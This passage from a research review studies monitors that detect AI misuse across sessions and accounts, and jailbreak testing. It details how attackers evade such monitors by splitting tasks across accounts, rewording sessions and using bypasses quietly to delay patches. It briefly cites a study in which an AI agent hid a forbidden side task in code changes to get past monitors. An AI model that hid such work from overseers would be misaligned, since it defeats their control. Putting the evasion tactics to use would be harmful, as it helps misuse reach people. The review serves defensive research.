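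Azarafrooz built CSTM-Bench, a benchmark of 54 synthetic histories, to compare monitors. Each history involves a company's AI agent with a written policy that defines violations. The benchmark includes 26 attacks, such as piecing together confidential information from many harmless questions. Another 14 histories are plainly benign, and 14 are benign but resemble attacks, such as a long run of routine approvals.

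Three monitors used the same Claude model but read different amounts of each history. One judged each session alone, one read the full log, and one read a memory of the 50 highest-ranked messages. Azarafrooz then made a second version of the attacks by having another Claude model reword the sessions that the single-session monitor had flagged, without changing their concrete details.

| What the monitor read | Attacks caught, original | Attacks caught, reworded | False alarms on benign histories that resemble attacks |
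|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| Bounded memory | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

Judging each session on its own caught all of the original attacks (first column), so detecting them didn't require memory. After rewording, 12 attacks no longer contained any session that looked suspicious by itself. Of these 12, the full log caught five and the bounded memory caught six. Most of the bounded memory's lead over the full log therefore came from attacks that still had at least one suspicious session.

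In the reworded version, the full-log monitor missed six attacks that the single-session monitor still caught, apparently because the many routine-looking sessions outweighed the few suspicious ones. The longest log filled only about 15% of the model's context window, so lack of space didn't cause the misses. A provider therefore can't solve the problem just by giving a long-context model everything an account has sent.

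The rewording also shows the limits of the argument from information theory. The inequality bounds how much an ideal reader could learn from the prompts, but a false explanation can mislead a real monitor. When only the wording changed, two of the monitors missed nearly half the attacks they had caught before. This supports Isak and Dressman's view that intent is easy to disguise, although CSTM-Bench didn't test a monitor of capabilities.

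Azarafrooz calls all these results directional because the samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for recall after rewording is roughly 54% to 86% for the bounded memory and 32% to 68% for the full log. The rewording model received the first monitor's reasons for each flag, which made the test harsher than real life in one respect. But the model never targeted the bounded memory, and an attacker who adapted to that monitor would probably evade it more often.

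Tracking capability also misses some misuse. The Moscow procurement manager's stated purpose was the only sign of misuse, and the requests for price quotes would not have added anything to an inventory. Magnet also adds nothing to the inventory when a request is refused, because a refusal supplies no component, so an account could try hundreds of times to get forbidden help and still have an empty inventory.

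Isak and Dressman recommend keeping intent and capability as separate signals so that each organisation can decide how to weigh them. This seems better than choosing one. An organisation could review an account more closely, rather than ban it, if the account has a full inventory but no sign of bad intent, or clear bad intent but an empty inventory.

Liao and colleagues show how a monitor could use a user's intent without relying on what the user says about it. They trained a small model to find earlier queries that serve the same goal as a new one, even when the subjects differ. A second model then judges the new query together with those earlier ones. When the search returned one earlier query, recall was 39% to 54%, depending on the second model. With five, recall rose to 59% to 77%, and precision was 86% to 95%.

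When the search ran on 50,000 real queries, many of them unrelated, the top result belonged to the same project about 95% of the time. This rate fell to 77% when the researchers added queries on similar subjects with different goals. These errors can hurt honest users, because the monitor may mistake unrelated questions for parts of a harmful plan. Magnet avoids this error by checking the replies against a fixed list, but it misses any harm that isn't on the list.

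### When the first flag comes

Recall doesn't measure how quickly a monitor detects misuse. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) also measured this in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They assembled about 6,200 synthetic records of AI agents at work. In some, the user decomposes a harmful task into smaller requests. Others involve prompt injection, in which a malicious instruction reaches the agent through a tool such as email.

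For each harmful record, the researchers defined a harm window. It opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when the agent carries out the overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside this window. The table gives the results for four monitors on decomposition, using the model from the researchers' main tests and allowing false positives on up to 10% of benign records.

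| What the monitor judges | Recall | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78% | 33% |
| The intent of all the tasks so far | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, given the conversation so far | 94% | 43% |
| Relevant passages extracted from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

Memory again raised recall, this time within a single conversation. But even the monitors that judged the agent's actions placed their first flag in the window for only 33% to 50% of harmful records. The monitor that judged intent did so for 17%, partly because it often flagged the user's request one message before the agent acted on it, which was too early to count. Correcting for this raises its figure to 41%. All four figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same records they used for the test. Setting thresholds on separate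 records lowered the share first flagged in the window by about 12 percentage points on average.

Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of the early flags and found that 18 were for preparation, such as looking up a target's details, which their definition of harm deliberately excluded. Two were for steps that were already harmful, and only one was baseless.

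Whether an early flag is a failure depends on how the provider uses it. A flag that stops the agent may interrupt innocent work, but a flag during preparation that only adds evidence to the account is valuable, because the provider can start watching more closely before any harm occurs. The low scores are therefore a more serious problem for automatic blocking than for account-level monitoring.

In some records, the agent refuses as soon as the user's plan would require a harmful step. On most models, monitors that judged actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these records. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as errors because no harm followed. A provider looking for persistent adversaries might disagree, since repeated refusals on one account are useful evidence.

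The 10% limit on false positives is much looser than a large service could accept. At a 2% limit, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type had no usable threshold, because too many benign records scored as high as the harmful ones. Averaging several weak scores over an account's history might separate the two groups better, but this benchmark can't test that because records are scored separately. The researchers call decomposition across sessions a natural next step.

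Work in a related field gives some support for tracking suspicion over time. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland in which an AI agent hid a forbidden side task in a series of code changes. The agent still got past monitors that were given more of the history, but a monitor that tracked the build-up of suspicion caught it.

### Attackers who change course or change accounts

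The attacker in *Magnet* neither adapts to the monitor nor changes accounts, so the 75% recall is weak evidence of how well the monitor would catch someone who does either. Pramod and colleagues ran a small test of adaptation, in which a model reworded records that a monitor had caught. The reworded records escaped detection in at most 2 of 40 decomposition cases, but the model couldn't change what the agent had done, whereas a real attacker could try a different plan.

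None of these experiments with language models lasted for months. The researchers prepared the attacks in advance or ran them from a fixed plan, so no attacker lost an account, worked out why and came back. The products also had no memory of earlier conversations. Isak and Dressman note that such memory could help a monitor by gathering evidence in one place, but could also help an attacker by carrying work from one session to the next.

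Changing accounts is simpler than adapting to the monitor, and it defeats any history kept under one user ID. *Blacklight* (2020) criticised the image detector of Chen and colleagues as vulnerable to a persistent attacker with several accounts. A per-user history still makes the attacker's work harder. In the example with components A to E, no account can hold more than two without being flagged, so an attacker who wants all five needs at least three accounts. That is a real obstacle if each account requires a verified identity, but a small one for someone with access to a reseller's pool of accounts.

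Isak and Dressman suggest tying the inventory to something harder to multiply than a user ID, such as a payment method or a device. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) observes that stateful monitors have performed well when they had access to the whole history the attacker drew on. Once an attacker splits that history across accounts, the same monitors can work only as well as the provider's account linking.

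## Experiments with monitors that link separate accounts

A monitor that follows one user, as Magnet does, works only if the provider knows which sessions belong to that user. University of Pennsylvania researcher Davis Brown led a 2025 study that assumes the provider knows this and a 2026 study in which the monitor has to find related activity across accounts by itself.

### Measuring help and detection together

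In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker with access to a weak model that has no safeguards and a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The strong model adds danger only if it helps with tasks that the weak one can't do alone. They define misuse uplift as the share of harmful tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help, minus the share the weak model completes by itself.

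An attack is useful only if it provides uplift and avoids detection, but existing question sets could not measure both. Weak models could already do most of the tasks that strong models refuse, so there was little uplift to measure. Models almost never refused harder questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of one leading set, so a monitor that flagged those questions would flag permitted use.

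The researchers therefore generated thousands of new biology questions and kept the 50 that weak models usually got wrong, that a safety-trained model refused to answer, and whose answers several strong, willing models agreed on. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered only 1.3% correctly because it nearly always refused. The best of four conventional jailbreaks raised this to 18.7%. Accuracy reached 50.6% when a weak model split each question into harmless-looking parts and combined GPT-5's replies, although the weak model alone did little better than guessing. Splitting had less of an advantage against models that refuse less, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, on which the best jailbreaks worked slightly better than splitting. These were multiple-choice questions, so answering them correctly falls far short of being able to build a weapon.

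### A buffer of suspicious requests

The parts of split questions were also harder to detect than jailbreaks. The researchers measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard, a standard safety classifier, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the parts. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

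Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues then tested monitors that judge a user's queries together. A simple monitor that read each user's latest queries worked when about half of them were harmful, but an attacker could add harmless queries until the harmful ones were no longer among the latest. Their stateful monitor instead kept the 30 queries with the highest suspicion scores from a history of up to 400, and a language model judged those 30 together. With a larger model, Llama 3 70B, as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 for single queries to 0.86 for users. With the trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so keeping the most suspicious queries helped much more when the judge could reason about them.

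Harmless queries still caused many false positives when they greatly outnumbered harmful ones. The classifier that chose the 30 queries had an AUC of 0.76, so it ranked a harmless query above a harmful one about 24% of the time. In a history of 40 harmful and 360 harmless queries, the average harmful query would rank below about 86 harmless ones. Some harmful queries would enter the buffer, but harmless ones could fill most of it. An honest customer with a long history also risks a false positive, because the monitor evaluates them by their 30 most suspicious queries.

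The harmless users in this test asked about parts of biology questions that models normally answer, so they were harder to distinguish from attackers than most customers would be. The test also measured uplift and detection separately, so it doesn't show how often an attack both succeeded and escaped the monitor.

The monitor assumed that each attacker kept one identifier. The researchers argue that rotating accounts takes effort, such as repeated payment and identity checks, and may itself look unusual. This argument is less reassuring when an attacker buys access through a reseller, who does that work for them.

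### How the clustering monitor works

The online monitor of Brown, Bhargav and colleagues doesn't need to know who owns an account. It compares each new request with earlier activity from all accounts, in five steps:

1. A standard monitor gives the request, together with its conversation so far, a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the same text into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors.
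3. The monitor compares the vector with the centre of each existing cluster. If the closest centre is similar enough, the request joins that cluster and shifts its centre slightly. Otherwise, it starts a new cluster.
4. The cluster stores the request and its score, discards duplicates, and ranks what remains by suspicion.
5. If the evidence is strong enough, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether to allow the new request.

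For a new vector *e*, the monitor finds the cluster *j* whose centre *c*ⱼ gives the largest inner product ⟨*e*, *c*ⱼ⟩. If that value is below a threshold τ, the monitor starts a new cluster.

A request reaches the language model if its own score is high, but not high enough for an immediate refusal, or if its cluster has accumulated enough evidence. The cluster condition requires *k* earlier examples above a minimum score and a sum of the *k* highest scores above a second threshold. Several moderately suspicious requests can therefore trigger a review that none would have triggered alone. The model's instructions give more weight to similar steps in different sessions than to repetition within one session.

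Storing clusters makes the search practical. Comparing a request with all *N* earlier transcripts takes computation proportional to *dN*, where *d* is the length of the vectors, and rebuilding the clusters each time takes computation proportional to *dN*². Comparing the request with *M* cluster centres and sorting the results takes computation proportional to *dM* + *M* log *M*. If a million transcripts formed 10,000 clusters, the monitor would make 10,000 comparisons instead of a million.

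These comparisons are fast. The last step, in which a language model reads a file of evidence, is slow, but few requests reach it. As a result, about 99% of traffic in the experiments had almost the same delay as with a standard monitor, and the delay was noticeably longer for the rest.

### Results on divided tasks

The researchers tested the monitor on hacking exercises that an attacker split across separate accounts. The model directing the attack solved none of ten difficult exercises alone, but solved 37% to 40% with help from a stronger model that saw only parts of each task. A standard monitor caught these attacks a fifth as often as attacks whose parts were all in one conversation.

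The main test hid 50 such attacks in harmless traffic, mostly records of AI agents writing code or using websites. At the larger scale, 272 harmful conversations were mixed with 27,200 harmless ones. Both monitors used the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, as their judge.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
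| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Clustering caught more attacks at similar false positive rates, but recall fell as harmless traffic increased. The researchers repeated the test with different harmless conversations but the same 50 attacks, so the gap in the last two rows is about five attacks, and the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

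Recall here is the share of campaigns in which the monitor refused at least one harmful request. The attacker may have obtained much of the work before that refusal and may continue from other accounts after it.

The monitor also caught attacks earlier. With a hundred harmless conversations per harmful one, a more sensitive setting caught 85.0% of attacks, and its slowest detections came after about 25 harmful steps. The standard monitor caught 68.3%, and its slowest detections came after 37 steps. A missed attack counts as lasting its full length, so part of the drop from 37 to 25 comes from missing fewer attacks. The sensitive setting wrongly refused something in 4.30% of harmless conversations, but the standard monitor would have had to do so in 9.01% to catch the same share of attacks.

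### Two months of attacks by testers

Six testers then attacked successive versions of the clustering monitor for two months. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They knew exactly how the monitor worked, could see its scores and cluster assignments, and could erase its memory of their activity.

The researchers found two weaknesses. Superficial changes in wording could spread one attack over several neighbouring clusters, so no single cluster quickly gathered enough evidence to trigger a review. Ambiguous examples could also stay in a cluster for too long and cause false alarms about later requests. They responded by matching each request to a group of related clusters, removing duplicates, and showing the language model only the most suspicious examples.

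Some testers tried to mislead the model that judges the clusters, for instance with fake approvals. The monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions, or 82%. It caught all 29 sessions in which testers split a task within one conversation.

The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which the researchers hadn't designed it to do. Testers reused variants of the same jailbreak under different user IDs, so the monitor could compare several versions of an attempt that might have looked harmless alone. It became more likely to flag a request as related activity accumulated in other sessions. More text within the same conversation helped only up to a few thousand tokens (word fragments).

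An attacker who finds a working method has good reason to reuse it, and one who is still refining a method will produce many similar failures. Switching accounts does not hide either pattern from a monitor that compares content across accounts, so a provider that also keeps the failed attempts can learn from how the attacker adapts.

Few published tests simulate a patient, adaptive adversary as closely as this one, but its testers could see the monitor's scores and erase its memory, which real attackers can't do. They also didn't have to pay for new accounts or risk losing a valuable one. The exercise shows which weaknesses skilled people find in two months, but not how long a real operator's accounts would survive.

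### False alarms at the scale of a real service

Misuse is far rarer on a real service than in these tests. The F1 score depends on the share of harmful cases in the data, so Pramod and colleagues avoid it in their own benchmark.

Even in the larger clustering test, the monitor wrongly refused something in about 400 of the 27,200 harmless conversations, a false positive rate of 1.47%. Only 272 conversations were harmful, so most conversations with a refusal were harmless.

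Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and 100 of them are harmful. At the same false positive rate, the monitor would interrupt about 147,000 harmless conversations a day. If it caught two-thirds of the harmful ones, about one interrupted conversation in 2,200 would be harmful. For half of the interrupted conversations to be harmful, the provider would have to cut that rate to about 0.0007%.

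The errors would also accumulate for individual customers. If the errors were independent, an honest customer would have an even chance of being wrongly refused at least once in 47 conversations.

These calculations assume that the false positive rate stays the same as traffic grows, which may be optimistic for a monitor that clusters requests. Suppose a cluster needs five suspicious examples to trigger a review, and one harmless request in a thousand looks that suspicious. A cluster of 1,000 harmless requests has only a 0.4% chance of reaching five. A cluster of 10,000 has a 97% chance, so nearly every popular subject would eventually trigger a review. The language model could dismiss most of these cases, but each review would add delay and another chance of error.

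A provider could limit this by using narrower clusters, judging the proportion of suspicious requests instead of their number, or letting old examples expire. But an adversary can more easily split narrow clusters or dilute a proportion with harmless requests, and can wait for old examples to expire.

### Linking by content alone

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the provider has no reliable information about accounts. Its monitor, also called TwinGate, uses an embedding model trained to place requests that serve the same harmful goal close together, even if their subjects look unrelated. The monitor blocks a new request if it falls close enough to any earlier one.

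This training could also group innocent people with similar interests. TwinGate therefore uses a second, untrained embedding model to recognise near-copies of earlier requests. A near-copy gets the same decision as the original, so a common harmless question that passed once will keep passing.

TwinGate blocked at least one request in over 76% of divided tasks, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. The first block came, on average, at the second or third request. When the researchers required three earlier matches instead of one, recall fell from 77% to 51% and the first block came later. An attacker who knew the whole system succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 9% for one who did not adapt. The unadapted attacker succeeded less often than expected from the recall figure because its failed attempts stayed in TwinGate's memory and made later requests easier to recognise.

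TwinGate's 0.2% error rate is much lower than the error rates in the clustering experiments, but it applies to each request instead of each conversation. One server running TwinGate can process 1,700 requests a second. At that speed, it would wrongly block nearly 300,000 requests a day.

Memory is a greater problem for catching slow attacks. A single graphics processor could hold about 6 million requests, which would arrive in less than an hour at full speed. When memory runs out, TwinGate merges similar old requests instead of deleting them. In a test that spaced the parts of each attack as far apart as possible, detection held up when the memory could store a quarter of all traffic, but deteriorated badly at a tenth.

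At full speed, the server would receive about 13 billion requests over 90 days, and storing a quarter of them would take about 550 times the capacity of that processor. A provider could buy more storage and might merge old requests more efficiently, but this test provides little evidence about an attack spread over months on a busy service. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that keeping so many people's history for so long would also seriously intrude on their privacy.

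### When the content does not reveal the link

A later study with the same lead author, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, explains why better content analysis can't always solve the problem. Suppose three accounts each request one harmless component. They could belong to three strangers with separate projects, or to one attacker who combines the answers elsewhere. If the requests, times and account details are identical in both cases, any monitor that relies on them must make the same decision in both. A more intelligent model doesn't help, because this information doesn't show who receives the answers.

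The researchers built a test around this difficulty, using 91 programming tasks divided into components and 11,393 harmless requests for the same components. They allowed a monitor to block at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Within these limits, neither an adapted version of Brown's clustering monitor nor TwinGate stopped any of the attacks. The best practical monitor let 98% of them succeed.

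Even a monitor that knew exactly which component each request would supply had to refuse 22% of the matching harmless requests to stop every attack. A monitor that knew who would combine the answers could stop every attack without refusing any harmless request.

These results are consistent with the earlier successes. The attacks in the clustering experiments left similarities that the monitor could find. This test removed them by pairing each harmful request with harmless ones that asked for the same thing, and it let the attacker use accounts with no traceable connection. That is close to the worst case for a defender, and an attacker who reuses wording, payment cards or proxies will be easier to catch. In addition, the adapted clustering monitor read only requests, whereas the original could read the whole conversation.

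Retries helped the monitor when failed attempts resembled later ones, as with TwinGate. But they helped attackers who could change both the wording and the account without leaving a connection, because those attackers could learn from each allowed or blocked request. In one set of simulations, attackers who learned this way typically succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 47% for those who kept to a fixed approach.

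Account age can help when honest requests for a component usually come from established accounts and the attacker uses new ones, because the provider can refuse requests from new accounts. In the most favourable simulation, this stopped every attack that made a single attempt while refusing only 0.8% of the matching harmless requests. However, attackers succeeded 37% of the time with two attempts per component and 92% with sixteen. The rule is also unfair to new customers and would not stop attackers who use keys stolen from established accounts.

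### Payment, device and network signals

Evidence from outside the conversation can provide the missing link between accounts, but any kind of evidence can also make one operator look like several, or several innocent people look like one. The table gives common examples.

| Signal | May separate one operator's accounts when | May group innocent people when |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The parts of the task look unrelated | They have the same assignment or software problem |
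| Payment | A reseller pays with many cards | Relatives or colleagues share a card |
| Device | The accounts use different machines | They share a computer |
| Network | Traffic passes through many proxies | They share an office network or VPN |
| Identity document | Other people lend or sell their identities | The provider mistakes one person for another |

Content is the easiest signal to collect and the only one always present, but it is also the easiest to change, as Facebook found with phishing messages. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents that register many false identities. It treats limits on the number of identities per person as a foundation, and statistical detection of linked accounts as a way to recover when those limits fail. Phone numbers and credit cards can serve as limits because they often depend on an earlier identity check and are hard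 to acquire in bulk.

Combining signals can be much more powerful than using any one. Suppose one pair of accounts in a million has the same operator, and that requests match closely in half of those pairs and in 0.1% of unrelated pairs. A close match would then raise the probability of a common operator to only 0.05%. Suppose also that 20% of pairs with a common operator share a payment card, compared with 0.001% of unrelated pairs. If the two signals are independent, a pair that matches on both has about a 91% probability of having a common operator.

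The two matches often aren't independent, though. Colleagues on one project may share a company card and ask similar questions, so both matches may reflect the same innocent fact. Social networks face a similar difficulty. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes methods that find groups of fake accounts by combining what users write with whom they follow. It also describes a tool that looks for sudden changes in an account's writing style, which can mean that someone has sold or automated the account. Such a tool could help an AI provider notice a resold account, but a customer who starts using a new software tool might look much the same.

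Identity documents are a stronger signal, but requiring them excludes more people. In June, PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing to ask some users for government identification and, in some cases, a selfie. In October, some users said Anthropic had blocked them after they verified their identity with Russian documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). A passport can help establish that two accounts belong to one person, but it doesn't show where the holder lives or what they are using the model for.

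Monitors that link accounts by content are particularly likely to link security researchers by mistake. When someone publishes a serious software flaw, thousands of defenders may ask similar questions within hours about how it works, and a clustering monitor could flag this as a coordinated attack. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues instruct the model in their system not to refuse requests merely for mentioning vulnerabilities, but they also warn that their test policy may block legitimate defensive work. The harmless traffic in their main test came mostly from general coding and web tasks, so the false positive rate could be considerably higher for security professionals.

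A person whose request the monitor refuses because of other people's activity will also find it hard to appeal, because the provider can't show them the evidence without revealing other customers' conversations. Similar content therefore seems a reasonable ground for refusing one dangerous request or starting an investigation, but before closing a whole group of accounts, a provider should have independent evidence that they share an operator and should check each account for signs that it belongs to someone else.

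## What time-limited safeguard tests say about months of attack

Few published tests of AI safeguards last as long as the two months testers spent attacking the clustering monitor. Before releasing a model, developers usually run a fixed set of attacks against it and then ask people to look for new ones (red-teaming). The developers report refusal rates, hours of effort and numbers of successful attacks. These figures are hard to apply to an attacker who persists for months, because testers seldom lose accounts, pay for new ones or face a defence that changes in response to them.

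### Fixed attacks

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 97.3% of a fixed set of high-risk biology jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. Much of this gap arises because the prompts targeted earlier models rather than Astra. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used in training Astra, so Astra is less likely to have simply learned one attacker's style.

SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested Astra on biology requests with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol.

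Developers also rerun attacks that worked on earlier models, which they call regression testing. None of the cybersecurity jailbreaks OpenAI already knew about produced a qualifying exploit in its tests of Astra. Regression testing is useful against persistent operators, who will probably start with whatever worked before.

A fixed set can also favour the wrong design. Cunningham and colleagues found that running a weak classifier before a strong one sometimes worked slightly better than the strong one alone, because the weak classifier cleared harmless inputs that the strong one would have wrongly flagged. They warn that this may not hold against real attackers. An attacker who learns to get harmful prompts past the weak classifier bypasses the strong one.

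### Bounties and expert testers

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, offered outsiders bounties of up to $35,000 for getting past the classifiers that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each tester had eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered at least six of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. In the table, an attack is universal if it answered all eight to that standard.

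| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The top row follows the design that *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) introduced. The production version has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single discovered vulnerability. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and there would have been one or none about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed some of the questions and rewards between tests.

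Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version without finding a universal jailbreak. At 95% confidence, that result is still compatible with a rate of up to one per 580 hours, or about three and a half months of full-time work for one person. This estimate treats every hour as equally productive, but a real attacker would learn along the way.

Results also depend on who does the testing. The bounty produced no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts working outside the bounty found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. It worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber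 evaluation*, and took about six hours of effort, according to Digital Today.

Claude Fable 5's safeguards held up better. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and its own staff attacked them for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. SC Media reports that a public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. The public bounty produced two jailbreaks, each limited to particular, simpler tasks, and a private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced none.

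OpenAI hired four private companies to test Astra's safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them. The search had access to the model's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which an outside attacker wouldn't have. One part of the search used about 200,000 hours of processor time, equivalent to just over eight days on a thousand processors.

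### What the testers didn't have to face

The table shows how far each kind of test covered the conditions of a live service.

| Test | Bans and account costs | Patches | Months of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack set | None | None | None |
| Bounty for the production classifiers | None reported, and access was free | None reported | Limited: the one success took 30 hours |
| UK institute on GPT-5.5 | None reported | None reported | None: about six hours |
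| Private companies on Astra | None reported, through a special testing service | OpenAI repaired what they found | Some: they had tested earlier models |
| OpenAI's automated search | None reported | OpenAI added protections and tested again | Large amounts of computing instead |

Tests that leave out bans make an attack look easier than it would be. Testers in the bounty for the production classifiers averaged 114 attempts an hour. At that rate, the tester who succeeded after 30 hours would have made about 3,400 attempts. An attacker with one account who risked only ten attempts a day would need nearly a year to make as many. With 100 accounts, the attacker would need three or four days if the company linked none of them.

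Real attackers may also face the stricter refusals that OpenAI applies to higher-risk accounts. A tester whose failed attempts don't count against the account would never encounter them.

Other features of the tests also make the defence look stronger. The bounty paid for detailed answers to many questions, with no reward for staying unnoticed. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from people who had more than 5% of their queries blocked, to exclude those who just wanted free access to Claude. This is reasonable, but it would also exclude a careful tester who triggered few blocks. An attacker can also keep a bypass that a tester would give up at once by reporting it for $35,000.

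### Turning effort into an estimate of harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to connect such tests to real risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. In the paper's example, a hypothetical developer tries to show that an AI assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm.

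Experts write a set of requests that someone pursuing the harm would need answered. Testers then try to get answers, and the developer plots how many requests each tester has gotten answered against the time spent evading safeguards. Testers keep their accounts in this main test, but the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds the time it would take to get a new account. A separate team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't use.

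The developer then estimates how many people would put in that much time. Annual risk is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the average damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to spend. Safeguards change *p*. If an attacker needs *r* answers and can use *Q* of them a day, the work takes *r*/*Q* days with an unguarded assistant and *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with a guarded one, where *E*(*r*) is the evasion time from the tests. The assistant's contribution is the risk with it minus the risk if nobody had released it.

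To take a simple case, suppose 20 people a year attempt a harm, and everyone who works on it long enough succeeds.

| Situation | Work needed | Share who would persist | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 300 days | 1% | 0.2 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 60 days | 25% | 5 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 120 days | 10% | 2 |

The guarded assistant adds 1.8 successes a year. The developer multiplies that number by the damage from each success and compares the result with the limit.

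The model assumes that attempts are independent, that their number is fixed, and that time is the only thing the assistant changes. It also assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. It covers novices with less than $30,000, who must spend at least two weeks to have any chance of success. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false but think a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. They call the model a toy with highly uncertain parameters.

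The model's weakest point for patient adversaries is how it treats time. It assumes safeguards work by making people give up, which patient people don't do. It also needs to separate hours of work from days of waiting. Someone who makes a few attempts each evening for three months puts in little effort over a long period, so counting every calendar day as effort would exaggerate the deterrent. The assumption that attackers act independently is also doubtful, because a reseller who finds one bypass can serve dozens of customers with it.

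The safety case does allow for change after release. Testers keep working while the model is in use, for months if necessary, and may search the internet or buy bypasses on black markets. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues tested this one-month delay by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example figures, risk took three months to cross the limit because each attempt is slow. The developer would not have this margin if the harm took only days to carry out.

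### Patching after a bypass

Quick repair may matter more than a perfect initial defence. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a developer can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing one example. A language model wrote up to 1,000 variations on each example, and the researchers used them to train a classifier that screens prompts. Across six kinds of attack, this cut the success rate of attacks of the same kind by 99.6% on average, and of variants the classifier hadn't been trained on by 93.6%. Without the variations, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when the researchers used all of them.

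Peng and colleagues prepared the unseen variants in advance, so nobody was studying the patched classifier to find what it still missed. They also assumed that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after sending it. They think rapid response suits harms that need long interaction with the model but may be inadequate where a single answer does serious damage.

Providers have since built this kind of response into their operations. OpenAI runs a round-the-clock programme to investigate new jailbreaks. In 2025 the company took one business day to fix two flaws that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found in its ChatGPT Agent, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). That day was presumably counted from when the testers reported the flaws. An attacker doesn't report flaws, so the provider has to notice them before it can start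 fixing them.

Faster patching reduces the share of time an attacker has a working bypass. Suppose an attacker takes 10 days to find a bypass and the provider patches it 5 days after its first use. The attacker then has a working bypass for 5 days in every 15, or a third of the time. If the provider patches it within 1 day, this falls to 1 day in 11, or 9%. A static test would show the same failure in both cases.

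The advantage shrinks if each patch is easy to work around. An attacker who can adapt an old bypass in 2 days would have a working bypass a third of the time even if patches take only 1 day. An attacker who keeps searching while using the current bypass would also do better, with a working bypass half the time if patches take 5 days and 10% of the time if they take 1 day.

### How quiet use delays the patch

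These figures treat the patching time as fixed, but an attacker can lengthen it by using the bypass less often. Suppose the provider notices a bypass once it has produced 80 harmful answers, then takes 1 day to patch it. The patch comes after 5 days, as before, if the attacker gets 20 answers a day, but after 41 days if the attacker gets only 2 a day. The table follows each attacker through the first year, assuming every search for a bypass takes 10 days.

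| Use of the bypass | Provider's memory | Patch comes after | Time with a working bypass | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 a day | Unlimited | 5 days | 33% | 2,400 |
| 2 a day | Unlimited | 41 days | 79% | about 570 |
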